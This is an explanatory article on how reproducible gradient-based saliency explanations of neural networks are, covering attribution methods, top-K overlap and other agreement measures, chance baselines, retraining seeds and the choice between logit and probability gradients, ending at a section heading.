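# Reproducibility of gradient-based saliency explanations of neural networks

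## What a saliency explanation is and what it means to reproduce it

A saliency explanation of a neural network gives each part of the input a score for how strongly the network's output responds to that part. The parts, or features, may be the pixels of an image, the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, or the columns of a table, such as income and age. An attribution is the list of these scores for one prediction of one model. A saliency map is an attribution computed from the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the input. People often draw it as a heatmap. Developers use attributions to debug models and to look for unfair reliance on a feature. Companies can use them to give a customer reasons for a decision. The reader often sees only the few features with the highest scores.

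Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its network scored the applicant as a bad risk. A saliency method ranks five features highest: the loan's duration, its size, the balance of the applicant's current account, age, and years in the present job. Some months later, the bank retrains the network on the same data with the same program. It changes only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The second network is as accurate as the first and leads to the same refusal, but its top five features are savings, housing, other debts, the loan's purpose, and its duration. An applicant who spent those months building up the current account because of the first list would find that its balance is no longer in the top five.

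The case is invented but realistic. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, found that networks of similar accuracy on a public set of German credit records shared, on average, fewer than two of their top five features. Whether either of the bank's lists is wrong depends on how the bank produced the scores and which steps it repeated.

### How gradients turn into scores

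Write $f$ for the function that a network computes from its $n$ features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with a single number as output: the score for the class "bad risk", say. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ moves slightly and the other features stay put. The gradient at a point is the list of all $n$ partial derivatives there. For

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$$

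the partial derivatives are $2x_1$ and $3$. At the point $(2, 2)$ the gradient is therefore $(4, 3)$: raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.04, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 raises it by 0.03. At $(1, 2)$ the gradient is $(2, 3)$ and the second feature leads. Only a linear function has the same gradient everywhere.

The plain gradient method uses the size of each partial derivative as the score:

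$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradient saliency to deep image classifiers. They reasoned that a linear function approximates the network close to a given image, and that the size of each weight in that function measures the pixel's importance. A colour pixel has three input values, so they kept the largest of its three absolute derivatives. Others keep the sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found absolute values clearer on photographs, but they note that the sign is informative where the object always has the same colour, as with white handwritten digits. The choice can change how features rank. If two features have derivatives of −5 and 4, the first ranks higher by absolute value and the second ranks higher by signed value.

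Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example in which this product and the plain gradient rank the inputs in opposite orders. A model forecasts capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, for someone with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradient, $(1.05, 10)$, correctly shows that the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, the amounts each investment adds to the total,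 so the first ranks higher. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by the input also gives any feature with the value zero a score of zero, so if black is stored as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted.

Integrated Gradients addresses a weakness of any gradient at a single point. Where a function has levelled off, the gradient is zero, however much the feature contributed on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. They follow the straight line from baseline to input, average the gradient along it, and multiply by the distance covered in each feature:

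$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points. The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, apart from the error of that sum, a property called completeness. They also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this for $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets ½. With $(1, 0)$, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changes along the line. Both answers are correct, but someone who reruns the explanation without knowing the baseline may well get different scores.

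SmoothGrad is a response to the speckled look of most saliency maps. Smilkov and colleagues took an image and a copy with noise too faint for a person to see, and followed the derivatives for one pixel along the line between the two. The network classified every image on that line correctly, yet the derivatives swung widely. The method adds random noise to the input $m$ times and averages the gradients:

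$$a_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They found that a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of input values worked well, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies. Sarpong and Commey add that with signed derivatives, as here, the average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of $f$. Some implementations average absolute values instead, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

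Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their weighted activations, so that the total stays roughly the same. Shrikumar et al. and Ancona et al. both prove that the basic form of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

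Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional image networks. It weights each feature map of a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The resulting coarse heatmap ranks regions of the image but cannot separate neighbouring pixels.

Applied to $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, where the output is 10, the four formulas give these scores:

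| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 3 | 7 | $x_1$ |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 6 | 14 | $x_1$ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $(0, 0)$ | 4 | 6 | 10 | $x_2$ |
| SmoothGrad, average over many draws | 4 | 3 | 7 | $x_1$ |

Integrated Gradients puts the other feature first because the derivative for $x_1$ reaches 4 only at the end of the line and averages 2 along it. Methods often disagree in this way. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. Such disagreement is not a failure to reproduce, since the second method measures something else. A fair repetition uses the same method with all the same settings.

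### The top-K set

The top-K set is the $K$ features with the highest scores, in any order. People report it because readers can take in only a few features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 scores, and a letter to a loan applicant has room for only a handful of reasons. Black and colleagues, who compare top-5 sets, remark that with tabular data often only the most important features are of interest as an explanation. Programs also use top-K sets. Simonyan and colleagues took the highest-scoring 5% of pixels as a first guess at where the object was and built its outline from there.

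A top-five list doesn't show how close the sixth feature came to being included. If the fifth feature scores 0.310, the list looks the same whether the sixth scores 0.309 or 0.02. The gap between the fifth and sixth scores, called the margin, determines how much error the scores can contain before the set changes. Changes in the order of the top five, however large, don't affect the set.

### Three ways to repeat the work

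The weakest form of reproduction is recomputation, which means running the same method with the same settings on the same trained model and input. The plain gradient has one value at a given point, so the scores should not change except by rounding. SmoothGrad, however, draws fresh noise on each run. For the function in the table, with $\sigma = 0.3$, the score of $x_1$ is 4 plus twice the average of the noise. With a single draw, it falls below $x_2$'s score of 3 about once in twenty runs, which changes the top feature. With 50 draws, the chance of this is negligible. A difference on recomputation is a fault of the procedure, since neither the model nor the input has changed. If the bank's first list changes in this way, the bank should not have sent it. The cause may be too few draws, an unrecorded baseline, or dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training) left on by mistake.

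The second repetition keeps the model and the method fixed and changes the input slightly, for example by adding faint noise to an image or rounding an income to the nearest hundred. The change has to be too small to matter to a person, and the prediction should stay the same. For the earlier function $x_1^2 + 3x_2$, the gradient is $(3.1, 3)$ at $x_1 = 1.55$, which ranks the first feature higher, and $(2.9, 3)$ at $x_1 = 1.45$, which ranks the second higher. Both gradients are exact, and the order changes because the function curves, so an explanation can fail this test without any error in the calculation. An explanation that fails holds at one precise point but not around it, which makes it of little use to an applicant whose income the bank knows only to the nearest hundred.

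Retraining with a new seed produces a model with different weights, even when the data, architecture, training program, input and attribution method stay the same. A difference between the explanations may then reflect a real difference between the models, because two networks can give the same answers and have different gradients. Black and colleagues prove this for classifiers that assign one class where the output is positive and the other where it is negative. They start with any unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. In each region where the classifier gives one label, they add a constant to $g$ so that it has the correct sign, which leaves its gradient unchanged. The new classifier gives every input its old label but has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the class boundaries. The theorem doesn't establish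 how much real training runs differ, which has to be measured.

Both of the bank's lists may thus be correct, each about its own network. Black and colleagues interpret differing attributions as a sign that the models reach the same prediction by different processes. The bank can still use the first list to report what its deployed network responded to, but the disagreement between the lists weakens any claim about what makes applicants risky.

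*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of heat stress in corals, gives an example of the second sort of claim. The molecular features that gradient saliency selected were no more stable across seeds than a random choice, scoring 0.00 to 0.06 on an index where 0 is random and 1 is identical. A t-test, the textbook comparison of two group averages, selected identical features each time because it uses no seed. The study concludes that the saliency lists cannot serve as biomarkers, and it retracts a ranking from its own earlier versions. Thirteen samples is an extreme case. A coarser claim can also be reproducible when the top-K set is not. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of neural networks that plan vehicle routes, copies trained from different seeds shared only about half of their top three stops, but they agreed on the dominant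 family of features in 63 to 99% of cases, depending on the type of network.

In practice, it helps to recompute an explanation on the same network before comparing networks trained from different seeds, because the comparison across seeds also includes any error from recomputation. If two runs on one network differ in two of five features, a two-feature difference between networks is no evidence that training caused the difference.

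An attribution can pass all three tests and still not be faithful, that is, true to what the model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0 on every run and under any small noise, although the whole output is due to $x$. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, is worse. Sarpong and Commey report an experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in which its maps looked much the same after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers. Such maps should survive retraining very well, but only because they depend so little on the weights. Conversely, a faithful attribution can fail to reproduce. Two networks that use different features should have different attributions, and Smilkov and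 colleagues leave open the possibility that the scattered pixels in a noisy map are central to the network's decision. Reproducibility is easier to test than faithfulness because it only requires comparing two attributions. There is usually no correct attribution against which to check faithfulness, and Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that would distinguish a fault in the method from a fault in the model.

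## Measuring agreement between two explanations

Suppose a program explains the same prediction twice. It gives four features the scores (0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.13) the first time and (0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.13) the second. No score moves by more than 0.02, yet the top two change from features 1 and 2 to features 2 and 3. Common measures of agreement give very different values for this pair:

| Measure | What it compares | Value here | What it leaves out |
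|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Share of one top-K set that is also in the other | 0.5 | Order within the set, sizes of scores, everything below rank K |
| Jaccard index | Shared features as a share of those in either set | 1/3 | The same as overlap |
| Spearman correlation | Ranks of all features | 0.2 | Sizes of the gaps between scores, and whether a change is near the top |
| Pearson correlation | Scores of all features, relative to their average | 0.98 | A constant added to every score, a change of scale, and membership of the top-K set |

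Overlap is the number of shared features divided by $K$. Papers on robustness usually call it top-k intersection, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists it with Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations as measures that earlier work used. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one set, which is three here. For two sets of equal size it equals overlap / (2 − overlap), so it adds no information about a single pair. A Jaccard index of 1/3 corresponds to an overlap of 1/2, so someone who mistakes the index for an overlap will underestimate how much the lists agree.

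Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Both lists average 0.25, and the formula gives 0.0190 / 0.0194. The fourth feature contributes 0.0144 of the numerator, so the correlation is high mainly because both explanations score that feature far below the rest. This is of little use to someone who reads only the top two features. Cosine similarity, which *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses alongside top-k intersection, has the same formula without the subtraction of averages. It is above 0.99 here, and it tends to be high for any two lists of positive scores of similar size.

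Spearman correlation replaces each score by its rank. If $d_i$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 8}{60} = 0.2$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ treats a move of two places the same at the bottom of the list as at the top. In a list of 100 features, swapping ranks 1 to 5 with ranks 6 to 10 leaves $\rho$ above 0.99, although the two top-five sets have no features in common. Kendall's correlation, which counts the pairs of features that keep their order, also gives the top ranks no extra weight.

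The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing and applies only to heatmaps. A program slides a small window over both maps and compares the average, the variance and the covariance of the scores inside it:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) uses SSIM on 1,000 samples to compare attributions before and after randomising a network's weights. SSIM does not compare which pixels rank highest. It equals 1 wherever both maps are blank, so two maps that are blank in the same 90% of windows can score about 0.9 even if their highlighted regions are unrelated.

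For a top-K list, then, overlap is the measure that matches what the reader sees. It still needs a point of comparison.

### Agreement by chance and between different inputs

Take any top-K set and draw a second set of $K$ features at random from all $n$. Each feature in the first set has a probability of $K/n$ of being in the second. The expected number of shared features is therefore $K \cdot K/n$, and dividing by $K$ gives the chance overlap, $K/n$. With two features out of four it is 0.5, exactly the overlap in the example. A corrected measure sets chance to zero and perfect agreement to one:

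$$\frac{\text{overlap} - K/n}{1 - K/n}$$

The example scores zero, meaning that the two explanations agree on the top two features no better than random lists do on average, even though their Pearson correlation is 0.98.

If the bank's network in the earlier example takes 20 input features, two random top-five lists would have an average overlap of 0.25. The bank's two lists shared only the loan's duration, an overlap of 0.2, so the chance-corrected value is slightly negative. Random top-five lists also share three or more features about 7% of the time. Three shared features for one applicant are therefore weak evidence of reproducibility, and a useful average requires many applicants.

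Chance overlap also rises with $K$. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares explanations from networks of similar performance, plots overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features. Random sets would share 5% of their members at the top 5% and 25% at the top 25%, so raw overlap can rise with $K$ even if the explanations agree no better.

Two explanations can agree more than random lists would simply because the models rank much the same features highly for every input. The second baseline is therefore the agreement between one model's explanations of different inputs. Suppose that two networks trained from different seeds have an overlap of 0.60 on the same applicant's top five features, and that one network's lists for two different applicants have an overlap of 0.55. Corrected for chance, the overlap of 0.60 becomes 0.47. If 0.55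 replaces $K/n$ in the formula, it becomes only 0.11. Most of the agreement between the two networks would then come from features that rank highly for applicants in general, with very little specific to this applicant.

The comparison requires features that correspond from one input to the next. Table columns and pixel positions in images of equal size correspond, but the seventh word of one text has no counterpart in another. A high baseline is not a fault. A linear model's plain-gradient lists agree perfectly across inputs, so the corrected measure becomes 0/0 even though the explanation is stable. Reporting both overlaps is therefore better than reporting only the corrected value.

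*How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) proposes ReCo, a score that compares two groups of pairs of explanations by finding the distance threshold that best separates them. The score is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate at that threshold, minus one. If the pairs in one group explained the same input and the pairs in the other explained different inputs, a score of 1 would mean that a threshold separates the groups perfectly, and 0 would mean that no threshold does better than guessing.

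Neither baseline detects explanations that mostly trace the input, as those from guided backpropagation do, because their maps differ between images regardless of the network's weights.

### When the scores barely move but the top features change

The pattern in the artificial four-feature example also occurs with real data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average, over all subsets of the other features, of how much the prediction changes when that feature joins the subset. To leave a feature out, SHAP replaces its value with values from a sample of other people's records, called the background data. Averaging over every subset usually takes too much computation, so SHAP programs use a sample of the subsets.

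The study used four data sets with 8 to 16 features, two covering credit records, one diabetes and one income. It trained five types of model on each. It then held each trained model fixed, explained each person's prediction five times using 100 background records per run, and compared all ten pairs of runs. In a separate series, it changed the training seed. The measures included the Euclidean distance between the lists of scores and the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between the sets of top three features.

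Each measure had its own randomized baseline. For the Euclidean distance, Hwang and colleagues imagine two explanations that each divide a fixed total $T = 0.4$ at random among $n$ features. On average a share $p$ goes to the same $r$ leading features, about a third of them, and $\kappa$ controls how closely each draw keeps to that average. The typical distance between two such explanations is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\left(1 - \frac{p^2}{r} - \frac{(1-p)^2}{n-r}\right)}$$

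The baseline for the top-three sets comes from the Mallows model, which produces random rankings around a common order. A ranking's probability is multiplied by a factor $q$ below 1 for each pair of features it puts out of that order. This is a stricter standard than $K/n$, since the two random rankings already resemble each other. The threshold for each measure is the lowest baseline obtained when $p$, $\kappa$ and $q$ are varied over plausible ranges.

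For every data set and model, the Euclidean distance exceeded the threshold in 0% of comparisons, after rounding. For the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data, the Jaccard distance exceeded the threshold in 24% of comparisons on the income data, 28% on the German credit records, 30% on the diabetes data and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, the larger credit data set.

The contrast is partly due to the thresholds. When one of three features changes, the Jaccard distance is 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the 49% means that the top-three set changed in 49% of comparisons. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a lowest threshold of about 0.125. Explanations there differed by only 0.006 to 0.010, on average, from a reference that used all the background data, so a threshold that high could hardly detect anything. But the instability doesn't depend on either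 threshold, since the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons on the same data.

For one German applicant, the model predicted a bad credit risk with probability 0.94, and the set of top three features differed in all ten pairs of runs. Savings status ranked anywhere from first to fourth, and no feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. This case was unusual. For the median applicant in that data set, three features reached the top three in at least four runs.

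The study also shows that repeated runs can agree closely with each other yet differ from the reference explanation computed with the full background data. Summarising the background data by clustering made repeated runs much more alike, but on Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90% of the resulting explanations had a top-three set that differed from the reference by more than the threshold. For a decision tree, the figure was 89%, compared with 6% for ordinary random sampling.

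These rates are specific to SHAP and depend on how much it samples. With 1,600 background records instead of 100, the 49% fell to 19%. The rates do not apply to a plain gradient, which involves no sampling. The lesson about measures still applies, because small changes can reorder scores that are close together without changing the overall ranking much.

### Correlation with the mean explanation

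Comparing every pair of explanations becomes laborious when there are many retrained models. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert instead compare each model's explanation with the mean across all models. They arrange the scores for one text in a table with a row for each seed and a column for each word, and average each column to get the mean explanation. They then compute the Pearson correlation of each row with the mean explanation and average those correlations.

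They had earlier tried a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance of the mean explanation across words, and the noise is the variance across seeds for each word, averaged over the words. The trouble is that two sets of explanations can have the same ratio and agree to very different degrees. Compare these two pairs, each from two models and for a text of four words:

| | First model | Second model | Mean | Signal / noise | Correlations with mean |
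|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | (4, 3, 2, 1) | (6, 5, 4, 3) | (5, 4, 3, 2) | 1.25 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Pair B | (4, 5, 2, 3) | (6, 3, 4, 1) | (5, 4, 3, 2) | 1.25 | 0.60 and 0.87 |

Pair B is pair A with the two models' scores swapped for the second and fourth words. The swap leaves each word's mean and spread unchanged, so the ratio stays the same. But the models rank the words identically in pair A and disagree about the second most important word in pair B. Bogaert and colleagues give two further drawbacks of the ratio. Errors in estimating the mean explanation count as signal, which biases the ratio upwards, and the ratio goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero.

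Correlation, by contrast, cannot detect that the second model in pair A scores every word two points higher. The paper therefore uses correlation to compare designs, and box plots of each word's scores to examine a single text.

Correlations with the mean also run higher than correlations between pairs of models. In pair B, the two explanations correlate at only 0.12 with each other, and their correlations with the mean are higher partly because each explanation makes up half of it. Bogaert and colleagues avoid this overlap by cross-validation. They compute the mean from 90% of the models and compare it with the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times. Even then, the two kinds of correlation are not interchangeable. If every explanation is the same underlying list plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.9 with the true mean corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 (0.9 squared) between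 two models.

The mean of several models' explanations can also fail to match any one model's explanation. If half the models rely on one word and half on another, the average gives both words middling scores. The paper does not settle whether explanations form such clusters.

### Heatmaps that shift by a pixel

For images, unlike tabular data, top-K overlap can understate agreement because neighbouring pixels often show the same thing. Suppose the top-K pixels in one heatmap form a vertical line one pixel wide along the edge of a door. If the second heatmap has the same line one pixel to the right, the overlap is zero, although a person would see no difference. A solid block ten pixels wide would keep 90% of its overlap after the same shift. Plain gradient maps tend to be speckled, so small shifts reduce their overlap more than they would for a solid block.

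Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that overlap therefore makes attributions look more fragile than they are. They propose measures that tolerate small shifts. Let $S$ be the top-K set for the original image, $T$ the set for the changed image, and $N_w(S)$ all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S$. Their two versions of overlap are

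$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{K}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{K}$$

With $w = 0$, recall and precision both equal ordinary overlap. For one photograph of a flower, the top 1,000 pixels before and after a change designed to disrupt the explanation had an overlap of 0.14. With $w = 2$, recall was 0.40 and precision was 0.62. A related measure averages each pixel's score with its neighbours' scores and then computes the Spearman correlation between the two explanations. Another proposal is to choose a more spread-out top-K set by taking the highest-scoring pixel, excluding its neighbours, and repeating.

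On ImageNet photographs with random changes to the pixels, the plain gradient on a standard network had an overlap of 0.38 and a recall of 0.79 with $w = 3$. Overlap and recall were 0.26 and 0.71 for Integrated Gradients, but only 0.10 and 0.25 for layer-wise relevance propagation, so small shifts did not account for all of the disagreement.

Tolerance also raises the chance level steeply. With $w = 3$, each pixel covers a square of 49 pixels. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, two random sets of 1,000 scattered pixels have an overlap of about 0.02 but a recall of about 0.63. If the ImageNet figures are based on sets of that size, correcting for chance gives the plain gradient 0.37 by overlap and 0.43 by recall, a much smaller gain than in the raw numbers. Scattered pixels are too high a baseline for a map whose top pixels cluster, as the 0.25 for relevance propagation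 shows. Maps of other images from the same network are a fairer baseline because they have a similar texture.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to judge pairs of maps, and counted 70% of the answers as agreeing with the tolerant measure and 30% with plain overlap. The 70% includes people who found the two maps different but both relatable to the image, so the survey is weak evidence that the tolerant measure matches what people see. The choice of $w$ should depend on what the maps are used for. A shift of three pixels rarely matters when checking whether the network used the flower, but it can matter a lot if the highlighted object is only a few pixels wide.

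### Counting models instead of pairs

Twenty retrained models give 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, but the pairs' overlaps are not independent, because each model is in 19 pairs. A single odd model therefore lowers 19 overlaps at once. In the worst case, where each pair's overlap is the sum of one contribution from each model, the true variance of the average is 19 times what the formula for independent measurements gives, so the formula's standard error is about 4.4 times too small.

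A sound calculation of the uncertainty resamples whole models. A program draws 20 models with replacement from the original 20, averages the overlap over all pairs except those of a model with its own copy, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The spread of the averages shows the uncertainty due to the choice of models. The program should resample inputs in the same way, because a photograph with two nearly equal regions can produce low overlap in all 190 pairs. Bogaert and colleagues can use a simple interval for one text because they have one correlation per model. They transform each correlation by $\operatorname{arctanh}$ to make its distribution closer to normal, take the average plus or minus two standard errors, and transform back. With 100 models, they divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{100}$, not by the $\sqrt{4950}$ they would have used if they had counted pairs.

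Published error bars often do not show the uncertainty of the average. Those in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* are standard deviations over all combinations of model pair and input, so they describe how much individual comparisons vary. Comparisons can also outnumber the models and inputs they come from. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares the top 25% of tokens across all 45 pairs of ten copies of BERT, a language model. The 49% for Give Me Some Credit uses 90,000 comparisons, but they come from 9,000 people and five runs. More inputs make such a figure more precise for those runs or models, but only more runs or models can show how much it would change with another set.

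## Recomputing the explanation of one fixed model

Suppose an auditor receives the bank's network, one applicant's record and the top-five list from the refusal letter, and tries to produce the same list. The auditor should first settle which output to differentiate, because every later setting acts on that output's gradient. The auditor should then match the method's settings, the random samples and finally the computer's arithmetic.

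### Which output to differentiate

A classifier usually computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

A program can differentiate the logit of the predicted class, its probability, or the logarithm of the probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the predictions do not determine the gradient of a logit. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. Then

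$$\frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{f_i}}{e^g \sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i$$

$$\nabla (f_i + g) = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, but it shifts every logit gradient by $\nabla g$, which can be any vector. Suppose the logits for "bad risk" and "good risk" are $2x_1 + x_2$ and 0. The gradient of the first logit is $(2, 1)$, so $x_1$ ranks first. Adding $3x_2$ to both logits leaves every applicant's probabilities unchanged, but the gradient becomes $(2, 4)$ and $x_2$ ranks first.

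In a network with fixed weights, $g$ is fixed too, so the logit gradient is the same on every run. The auditor gets a different list only by differentiating a different output. The argument matters more for interpreting the list than for reproducing it. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look sensible because they reflect which inputs the network treats as typical of a class, which is different from how it tells classes apart.

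The gradient of the log-probability does not have this problem:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Here $\nabla g$ cancels because the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of the probability is $p_i$ times this expression, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the negative of this expression. All three therefore rank the features identically for the plain gradient with absolute values. The rankings may differ with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, because those methods average gradients over many points and $p_i$ varies between points.

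Explaining the logit instead of the probability can give a very different ranking of features. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) considers a feature that raises every logit at the same rate $K$. Its logit gradient is $K$, however large, but the feature has no effect on any probability. If a network has a single output, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability, the logit is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the plain gradients of the logit and the probability rank features the same way.

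With several classes, the gradient of the log-probability is $1 - p_i$ times that of the log-odds, so it shrinks as the network becomes confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that this factor can suppress the signal in the related task of tracing a language model's predictions to its training examples. Multiplying all scores by the same factor doesn't change their ranking unless the scores become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

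Papers are often unclear about whether they differentiate the logit or the probability. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), a study of how settings affect attributions, defines the gradient map by the probability in the main text and by the logit in the supplement. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the choice substantially changed the benchmark results of gradient-based methods. Software can also hide the choice. The Captum library takes the index of the target output, as *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) describes, so the same call differentiates a probability if the network ends in a softmax layer and a logit if it doesn't.

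### Baselines and the completeness check

In Integrated Gradients, the meaning of a "zero" baseline depends on whether it is set before or after preprocessing. Image programs usually subtract the data set's average colour from an image before the network receives it. An image of zeros is black before this step and the average colour after it, which for ImageNet is close to mid-grey. A black pixel always gets a score of zero with the black baseline, but not necessarily with the average-colour baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses two baselines for recordings of brain activity, one of zeros and one of random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. To recompute a map that uses the noise baseline, someone else needs either the noise itself or the seed and those two statistics.

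The number of points along the path also varies. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use 200 steps and a black baseline, which they call standard practice. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) uses 20 steps. Completeness offers an apparent test of whether the number is large enough, since the scores should add up to the change in output. If the sum is off, the calculation has an error. If the sum is right, the top-K set can still be wrong, because the errors of different features can cancel. Take

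$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 2.4x_2 - x_2^2$$

at $(1, 1)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$. The exact scores are 1 and 1.4. A program that takes two steps and evaluates the gradient at the end of each gets 1.5 and 0.9. Both pairs add up to 2.4, the change in output, but the top feature is different. With ten steps the program gets 1.1 and 1.3, which is the right order. The check would have passed at any number of steps. Placing the points in the middle of each step would remove the error for this function, but the same cancellation can occur with cubic terms.

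The check can't identify the right baseline either. For the earlier function $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the baseline $(1, 0)$ gave the scores (0, 1), and the baseline $(0, 1)$ gives (1, 0). The output is 0 at both baselines, so both sets of scores are complete, although each assigns the whole score to a different feature. *IG2* (2024) reports that large steps gave complete but noisy attributions in a variant of Integrated Gradients that builds its own path. A better test of the step count is to double it and see whether the top-K set changes.

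### Noise level and sample count

In SmoothGrad, the noise level $\sigma$ determines how wide a neighbourhood the gradient is averaged over, and therefore what quantity is being estimated. The number of noisy copies only affects how accurately the program estimates that quantity.

Bansal and colleagues tested both on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They used two ordinary classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and robust versions of each, trained to resist small changes in the pixels. They first compared maps at a noise level of $\sigma = 0.2$ with maps at 0.1 and 0.3. The average Spearman correlation for the robust GoogLeNet was 2.5 times that for the ordinary one, whose average was therefore at most 0.4, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. They also compared maps from 50 noisy copies with maps from 100 to 800. The robust networks' maps hardly changed, while those of the ordinary networks agreed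 less on all three measures of similarity. They didn't measure top-K overlap, and they kept the number of path points for Integrated Gradients at 100.

More recent papers still differ in these settings. Myana and colleagues use 50 copies with a noise level of 10%, while *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* uses 20 copies with the same noise level. Newer methods can also add settings. The method Myana and colleagues propose has a temperature that controls how strongly the scores concentrate on a few features. They tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and recommended 3.

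### From many derivatives to one score

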